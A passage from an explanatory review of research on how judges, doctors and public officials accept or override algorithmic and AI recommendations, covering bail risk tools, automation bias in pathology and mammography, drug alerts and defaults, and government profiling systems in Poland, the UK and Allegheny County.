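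The result may not apply to a recommendation from a software company. Kentucky's recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Albright therefore measured the combined effect of the recommendation, the legislature's authority and the small extra effort of giving a reason.

### How both Kentucky results can be right

Stevenson and Doleac counted defendants who got out of jail before trial, while Albright counted those granted release without money bail at the first decision. These counts differ because many defendants pay money bail and go home. Suppose a judge releases 31 of 100 defendants without money bail and sets it for the other 69, of whom 32 pay, so 63 go home. After the law takes effect, she drops money bail for 15 more people. If 11 of them would have paid it, only four more people go home, for a total of 67. The split between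 11 and four is assumed, but it shows how a large change in bail decisions can produce a small change in release.

The baselines and periods also differ. A rise of 15 percentage points from 31% is an increase of about half, while a rise of four points from 63% is an increase of about 6%. Albright's data end in June 2013, while Stevenson and Doleac tracked the release rate for longer, until the gain had disappeared.

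In all of these studies, judges often overrode the recommendations. Adding the 15-percentage-point increase Albright found to the starting release rate of 31% gives 46%, so judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations to release. But the recommendations changed up to 15 of every 100 decisions.

### Sharing the blame

Because the judges already knew the risk levels, Albright proposes that the recommendation influenced them by changing the consequences they would face for a mistake. A lenient decision is visibly wrong if the defendant then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a harmless person kept in jail would have behaved. Stevenson and Doleac make the same point about elections, where voters may punish a judge for a bad release but hardly notice a needless detention.

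In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected penalty to herself from releasing a defendant with that from setting money bail. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of offending if released, and the blame would be a penalty of 10 units. The expected penalty for release is then 2. She puts the expected penalty for bail at 1.5, so she sets bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can point to the law if the defendant offends, and the blame drops to 7 units. The expected penalty for release falls to 1.4, so she releases him, even though she still thinks he has a 20% chance of offending.

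The model fits the Kentucky results, but Albright did not measure blame. Her direct evidence is anecdotal, such as reports that New York City judges told their courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Judges could also have become more lenient because they read the recommendation as guidance on how much risk the state wanted them to accept, which is the endorsement explanation for defaults. Comparing judges shortly before an election with those who had years left in office might help distinguish the two explanations.

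McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out a related theory in which a mistake hurts more when the person made it against a recommendation. A judge who follows her own values releases a defendant if the risk is no higher than this:

highest acceptable risk = cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a bad release)

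If a judge considers a bad release three times as bad as a needless detention, she accepts a risk of up to 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. When the algorithm recommends detention, a bad release brings her extra blame. If that blame makes a bad release four times as bad as a needless detention, her limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. She will now detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 22%, even though that estimate already includes what she learned from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a loss because her decision makes less use of what she learned in the courtroom. They propose that the algorithm give no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain.

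The same pressure could improve decisions if judges were too cautious to begin with, as Kentucky's legislature believed. Even a better-informed or more confident judge would still feel it, whether or not it improved decisions. Similarly, a claims handler who pays a claim that the AI recommended refusing may have to explain herself if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, whereas refusing an honest customer on the AI's advice may have no consequences for her.

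### Taking the recommendation away

If a recommendation to release protects officials from blame, removing it should make them release fewer people. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain immigrants, stopped its risk tool from recommending release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

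The fall is similar in size to Albright's result but in the opposite direction. However, she points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so officers may have released fewer people partly because the tool gave them a different picture of the risk. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, so the fall reflects supervisors' responses as well as officers'.

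### Overrides in New York City

New York City's tool predicts whether a defendant will return to court and recommends unconditional release for most people. The Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group at John Jay College, analyzed 251,917 hearings held between 2021 and 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*.

| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation |
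|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

Judges departed from the tool most often where a mistake would attract the most attention, which fits the blame explanation. They may also have been considering danger to the public, which the tool isn't designed to predict. How often judges followed the tool also varied by borough. In non-violent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of the recommendations to release, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

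The researchers had no comparison group of hearings in which judges saw no recommendation, and they did not watch any hearings or ask judges for their reasons.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compares judges who usually followed recommendations to release with judges who rarely did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, but their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. This suggests that the stricter judges were detaining many people without making anyone safer. About half of the variation in how often judges followed the tool was unrelated to anything the team could observe about the judges.

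### The few judges who beat the algorithm

An override is useful if the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how often this happens, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still responded to the tool, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. Some of that drop may be a response to the score, which changes at the same point.

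The overrides are difficult to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The team relied on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the behaviour of those defendants indicates what would have happened if the algorithm had released everyone below that score. The team extended this pattern across judges and scores to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if release decisions had followed the algorithm alone.

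They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Without this step, a strict judge would look skilful simply because she released fewer people.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10%, only about six judges, did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of them with confidence.

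The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have told them apart by how often they agreed with it. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money problems. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

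### A randomised trial in Dane County

The cleanest evidence on what a recommendation adds to a judge's own assessment comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw one in a randomly chosen set of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 hearings. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it.

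| | Judge saw no recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Judges in Dane County would have agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), about a fifth of the remaining 30%. Agreement was thus high and the recommendation had little influence, the opposite of Kentucky.

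The recommendation moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the overall share of defendants who received cash bail barely changed. A study that compared only that share would have missed this small effect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the recommendation made decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. The second kind of mistake can't be observed in any single case. But random assignment gives both groups about the same share of people who would have behaved, so this unknown share cancels out when the groups are compared. The error rate was the same with and without the recommendation. Following the tool every time would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need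 it.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but they held the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison also depends on the risk level at which the tool recommends cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still give poor recommendations if it is too strict, and following this one would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges chose it for 25%.

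The trial covers one county. The same judges handled cases with and without the recommendation, so anything they learned from the tool could have affected their decisions in the cases without it. That would make the tool's influence look smaller than it was.

### Race and the power to override

A judge who can override a risk score can also bring back the disparities that supporters hope the score will reduce. In New York City, the tool recommended release for 87% of Black defendants and 85% of white ones across all charges. In violent felony cases, judges granted unconditional release to 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white ones. The two pairs of figures aren't quite comparable, because they cover different sets of charges and the violent felony cases themselves may differ.

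Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe later work by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges' departures from the algorithm's sentencing advice were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the low-risk defendants whom judges detained against the recommendation were more likely to be non-white than the low-risk defendants they released. Both patterns could reflect prejudice or facts about the cases that are missing from the data. Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial gaps in detention among judges who followed the tool more often.

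*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, found that showing judges the recommendation had no substantial effect on racial differences in their decisions. It found tentative signs that the recommendation widened the gap between the sexes, with judges becoming more lenient toward women and stricter toward men whom the tool rated as risky.

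### Small average effects

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Besides the Dane County trial, they cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They see no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools, and note that the recommendations' influence declined over time in Stevenson and Doleac's work.

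Their conclusion about average effects is sound, but frequent overrides are weak evidence against over-reliance. Kentucky's judges overrode most recommendations and still changed many decisions because of them. A judge can also reject many good recommendations and accept the bad ones. To test for that, researchers need cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong. In Maryland, for example, some sentencing worksheets contained calculation errors, and judges partly followed the incorrect recommendations.

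### An AI assistant for Pakistani judges

A risk tool gives a judge one recommendation on one question, whereas a chatbot can help research the case, summarize the evidence and write the judgment. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a chatbot called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. They built it from OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to get the chatbot with training in how to use it, 180 to get the chatbot with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to get only the general course.

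Training led judges to use the assistant much more. Those who received it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had access but took only the general course. In a district where a fifth of the judges had both the assistant and the training, the estimates imply 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

To study the content of decisions, Mehmood and colleagues analyzed about 4,000 written opinions that the judges submitted. Opinions by judges with access contained more text that detection software classified as AI-written, although the increase was not statistically reliable for the group with targeted training. Length, readability and the number of legal arguments hardly changed. Bias concerning gender or religion did not change detectably.

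A GPT model measured quality by comparing opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. The model might be biased toward prose that another GPT model helped to write. Two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample without knowing which opinion was which, and they agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes such a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

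None of these measures shows whether the assistant changed who won. An opinion can be clear, well argued and free of biased language and still reach a different result than the judge would have reached alone. Appeals are an imperfect check, because people may accept a wrong ruling if they can't afford to appeal, and higher courts have not yet had time to reverse many of the decisions.

The chat logs give some idea of where the assistant could influence a ruling. Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided and wanted help with the wording. In another fifth, judges asked the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or draft an opinion or order with little input from them. It is still unknown how often judges adopted its answers.

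## Doctors given an AI's reading

Researchers can often check a doctor's judgment against a known answer, whereas a judge's decision to detain someone is hard to verify. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer, and a researcher can count the cells that a pathologist only estimates. Researchers can therefore tell whether the AI advice a doctor accepts is good or bad.

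When the correct answer is known, researchers can also define success. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that human oversight works if the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Doing better than the AI alone is a reason to keep the doctor, while doing no worse than the doctor alone is a reason to install the AI.

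### Tumour cells and the 25% line

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are cancerous, because the test can miss mutations if the share is too low. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25%. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, estimate this share in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the same experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

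| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI, although practice may have helped too, since the AI round always came second. The results look worse at the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the line. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

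Those 38 make up 7% of the 560 aided estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The risk must be higher than 7% when a correct expert gets wrong advice from the AI, because only those cases can produce this error, and the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake.

The team also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each source. Leaving out a small constant, the result was:

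final estimate = 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 35%. The formula gives her final estimate as 11 + 15.4, or about 26%. She has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate, but the sample now appears to have enough tumour cells for sequencing. If the test then misses a mutation, her colleagues may trust the result and choose the wrong treatment.

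With the countdown running, the pathologists gave almost equal weight to their own estimate (0.50) and the AI's (0.48). Without it, the weights were 0.57 and 0.41. Röseler and colleagues had found no such effect of time pressure on ordinary anchors, so the pathologists may have been using the AI as an adviser when they had no time to look properly. The countdown did not change how often they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the AI's. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects patients from its errors but also wastes its correct advice.

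These weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence. Someone whose first estimate was a bad guess will often get closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate, even if she ignores the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the change came from looking again.

The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad to some extent. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. A second look could explain part of the 0.74, but it explains the 0.30 less convincingly, because moving towards the AI in those cases usually meant moving away from the truth.

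### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice if a reliable AI later broke down. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the pictures of the sound also came from different recordings, another sign that something was wrong.

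The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. While the AI was working well, they did worse than the AI alone would have. After it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did when they classified the recordings without it. In the last block the correct answer always contradicted the AI, so the participants still deferred to it too much even though they overrode it 58% of the time.

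Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the recording and rate their confidence first, and could change their answer after seeing the verdict. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think about a case before they see the advice. It did not help, and in the last block the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that judging first made things worse.

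The judge-first group's answers before seeing the AI's verdict did not become reliably less accurate, even in the last block, where the pictures didn't match the sounds. This suggests the recordings hadn't become too hard. Participants had often entered the right answer and then changed it when the AI disagreed.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

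The trial fit a complete breakdown into 40 recordings, and participants had none of the other information a doctor gets from examining a patient. A real fault might be easier to notice because it lasts longer, or harder because it affects only a few patients.

A smaller experiment with mammograms also found little benefit from having doctors judge before seeing the AI's rating. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of an AI's ratings by one category and showed them to six breast radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after their own reading. The 36% may include mistakes they would have made anyway, whereas the 34% counts changes from a correct reading to a wrong one.

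### Twenty hours of training

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in the weaknesses of AI helps protect doctors from its errors, in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to question a chatbot and evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

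| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the gaps in the other three were about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. The errors had this effect even though only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

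The trial is good evidence that the flawed advice influenced these doctors, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Qazi and colleagues had no group without the chatbot, so some of the doctors who gave a wrong diagnosis might have done so without it. In that case, part of the gap between the groups comes from good advice helping the other group. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the problem, only that it didn't remove it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different way of showing doctors the advice.

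Medical knowledge seems to protect people from some kinds of persuasion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. When the tool explained its answer fluently, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong, but doctors did not show this pattern.

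### What radiologists do with an unmarked mammogram

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

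| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated. The study also compared good advice with bad, as the Pakistani trial did, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without any advice.

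Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme judge 60 mammograms, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the AI had got wrong.

| Median across readers | Alone | With AI |
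|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share the readers caught | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI marked: share the readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

The AI's two kinds of error had opposite effects on readers' accuracy. When it left cancers unmarked, readers missed many that they had caught alone. When it wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, they were more likely to clear her than when they read alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers wanted further tests when they read alone, but only two did after seeing the AI's three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

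A mark also gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject, which she doesn't have when the AI misses a cancer. Eye-tracking offers some support for this, since readers' eyes stopped slightly less often on mammograms with cancers that the AI had missed, at 0.44 stops a second compared with 0.47. The test set contained only 14 mammograms of each kind of error, and no group read them twice without the AI, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

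*Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

### Good advice that goes unused

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, radiologists and an AI read the mammograms. Radiologists then discussed the suspicious ones and decided which women to call back for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* groups the results by who flagged the mammogram. The last column is the product of the two before it.

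| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The radiologists recalled women flagged by one radiologist about three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but a far smaller share of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag had cancer. Among women recalled after an AI flag, 13% had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

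The 22% is not a fair measure of the AI's skill, because the radiologists may have recalled only the women with its most alarming flags. The last column avoids this problem by also counting the flags they dismissed. Flags from the AI alone still led to about twice as many cancers being found as flags from one radiologist, with a third as many recalls. The researchers planned to count the women who developed cancer before their next screening, to find out how many cancers the radiologists had dismissed.

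An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues may explain the underuse. Their radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as if it were independent of their own reading. Suppose a fracture is as likely as not before anyone sees the X-ray, and a faint line on it raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the radiologist and the AI had each reached 80% from separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If both are reacting to the same line, the AI's agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. Radiologists who overlook this can become too sure when the AI agrees, and still give it too little weight when it disagrees.

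Doctors can also gain little from a chatbot that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a chatbot. Doctors with the chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have gained little partly because they had to work out for themselves what to ask. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, similarly found that doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

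A steady habit of moving partway towards the AI's answer leads doctors both to follow bad advice and to ignore good advice. Suppose a pathologist estimates that a sample has 20% tumour cells and the AI puts it at 40%. With Rosbach and colleagues' average weights, she ends up at about 29%. If the true figure is 40%, she has made too little use of the AI, and if it is 20%, she has moved away from the right answer. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would improve one case and worsen the other, so she can do better in both only if she has a way to tell them apart.

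### Alerts and default orders

Doctors reject computer advice most often when it comes as a drug-safety alert. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the hospital's software shows a warning that she must respond to before continuing. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, reports in *When Algorithms Fail* that doctors ignore 90% to 96% of clinical alerts.

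These figures don't show that the doctors were wrong. Censinet also describes a system in which doctors had to go through 109 alerts to find one patient who needed treatment. A doctor who dismissed all 109 would be right 108 times, but the patient they missed could be seriously harmed. A high dismissal rate also doesn't mean that alerts have no influence. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts led to more prescribing errors.

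Doctors respond very differently when the software fills in the order. Mitesh Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a change at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that made the generic version of a drug the default unless the doctor ticked a box for the brand. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to 98%. Kit Delgado and colleagues (2018) studied two emergency departments that introduced a default of ten tablets for opioid prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from about 21% to 43%.

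Timing may explain much of this contrast. An alert arrives after the doctor has chosen a drug. To act on it, she has to reopen that decision and find an alternative, while dismissing it usually takes a click or two. A default order arrives before she has decided, and following it takes no work. Dismissing alerts and accepting defaults could then be the same habit of leaving a decision as it stands. A claims handler might likewise close a fraud warning that appears after she approves a payment, but accept a refusal that the software has already filled in, even if both come from the same AI.

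The mammography results partly fit this account. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone flagged some mammograms that the radiologists had not found suspicious, and the radiologists seldom changed their minds. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the lack of marks on a mammogram implied from the start that it was normal, and readers often accepted this.

But timing can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the heart-sound trial often gave up correct answers they had already entered. Unlike most alerts, the AI gave a complete replacement answer along with a claim of 96% accuracy, so changing their minds took almost no effort. The default drugs also had an advantage unrelated to timing, since a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand and most doctors had little reason to object to it. To separate these causes, researchers could give doctors the same advice at the same accuracy,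 as an alert for some and a preselected order for others.

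## Officials who sign off on a computer's finding, and what the law asks of them

Doctors can usually dismiss a computer's advice with a click or two. Officials in public agencies may have to write a justification or ask a supervisor before rejecting it, because the agency decides how much work it takes to agree with the software and how much to disagree.

Three public systems show what officials do under such rules. Polish job centres used one to sort unemployed people into groups, the UK Home Office uses one to pick immigration cases for action, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced one in 2016 to score reports of child abuse and neglect.

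| | Poland | Home Office | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official sees | One of three profiles, based on a questionnaire she has filled in | A prioritised list of cases, each with a suggested next action | A risk score from 1 to 20, with a flag on the most serious cases |
| Work needed to accept | None | Entering the action in the main casework system | Sending the case for investigation |
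| Work needed to reject | Typing a justification | Reportedly, giving a reason | Getting a supervisor's approval, if the case has a flag |

The Polish and British systems apply fixed rules, and Allegheny's is a statistical model, so none of them is as capable as a current AI system. But the officials who use them are in much the same position as the claims handler.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, counsellors at Polish job centres assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The counsellor interviewed each person briefly and completed a 24-question form. The software filled in eight of the answers from existing records, scored all 24 and proposed a profile. People in Profile III, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most employment programmes and had no right of appeal.

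Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but only 0.58% of all profiles had been changed. One reason for the small number of changes was that writing a justification took time and the ministry could check it. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in 2015 most interviews lasted four minutes or less.

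The low figure doesn't mean that counsellors thought the tool was right. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of staff called it useless for their everyday work. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

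Counsellors could get around the computer's finding by influencing the answers it was based on. They asked the unemployed person open questions, then ticked whichever standard answers seemed closest, without the person seeing the options. If someone said he would move abroad for a good enough salary, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to move abroad. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead, while others made sure a homeless person ended up in Profile III whatever his score.

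The agreement rate is therefore also misleading when a counsellor picks answers that lead to Profile II and then accepts Profile II. The records show that the counsellor accepted the computer's decision, although the counsellor determined the result. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found the same practice among the officers who calculate defendants' risk scores for courts in Virginia. They have to justify a formal override to the court in writing, but many told her that they also influenced the result informally. For example, defendants score better if they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer counted any work, taxed or not, toward those hours.

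Polish counsellors also had little to gain by changing a profile. Moving someone from Profile III to Profile II only let that person apply for programmes with few places. The ministry had already made the more important choice when it designed the formula, and a counsellor could not override that choice by correcting one person's profile. An internal report from 2013 shows that the ministry aimed to put 20% of people in Profile I, 60% in Profile II and 20% in Profile III. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which it estimated would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

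Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following year. The Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament listed the personal data the system could use. The ruling did not depend on whether the counsellors' review had any value.

### The Home Office's list

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to the department's records, and managers can narrow the results. Caseworkers then see a list of people in order of priority, each with an immigration action to consider next. According to the Home Office, IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

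In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International reported that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without giving a reason. The Home Office describes a more balanced system in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a freedom-of-information request. In its account, there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones. After accepting a recommendation, the caseworker still has to enter the action in the main casework system for it to be carried out.

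These accounts are compatible. Writing a reason for rejecting a recommendation may take less time than entering an action after accepting one, so accepting isn't clearly the easier choice. But a manager can question a written reason, and a caseworker who accepts a recommendation doesn't leave one. To test whether this affects decisions, the Home Office could require some randomly chosen teams to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting, then compare their rejection rates with those of other teams.

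Even a caseworker who examines every recommendation carefully can reject only what appears on her list. The Home Office says that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable case, so its rules largely determine whose case anyone looks at. A careful caseworker may help someone whom the rules wrongly rank near the top, but someone wrongly ranked near the bottom may wait indefinitely without anyone deciding anything about him. The ranking therefore frames the caseworker's choice in a way that a count of rejected recommendations wouldn't show.

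The regulator accepted the Home Office's account after reading the user guides, but it was deciding only whether the department could keep parts of the guides secret. It ruled that the department could, because people might use the criteria to avoid enforcement. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the rules rank cases.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. A screening tool uses government records to predict whether the child will be the subject of another call or end up in care. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

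For a time, a fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from incorrect data, often by treating missing information as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

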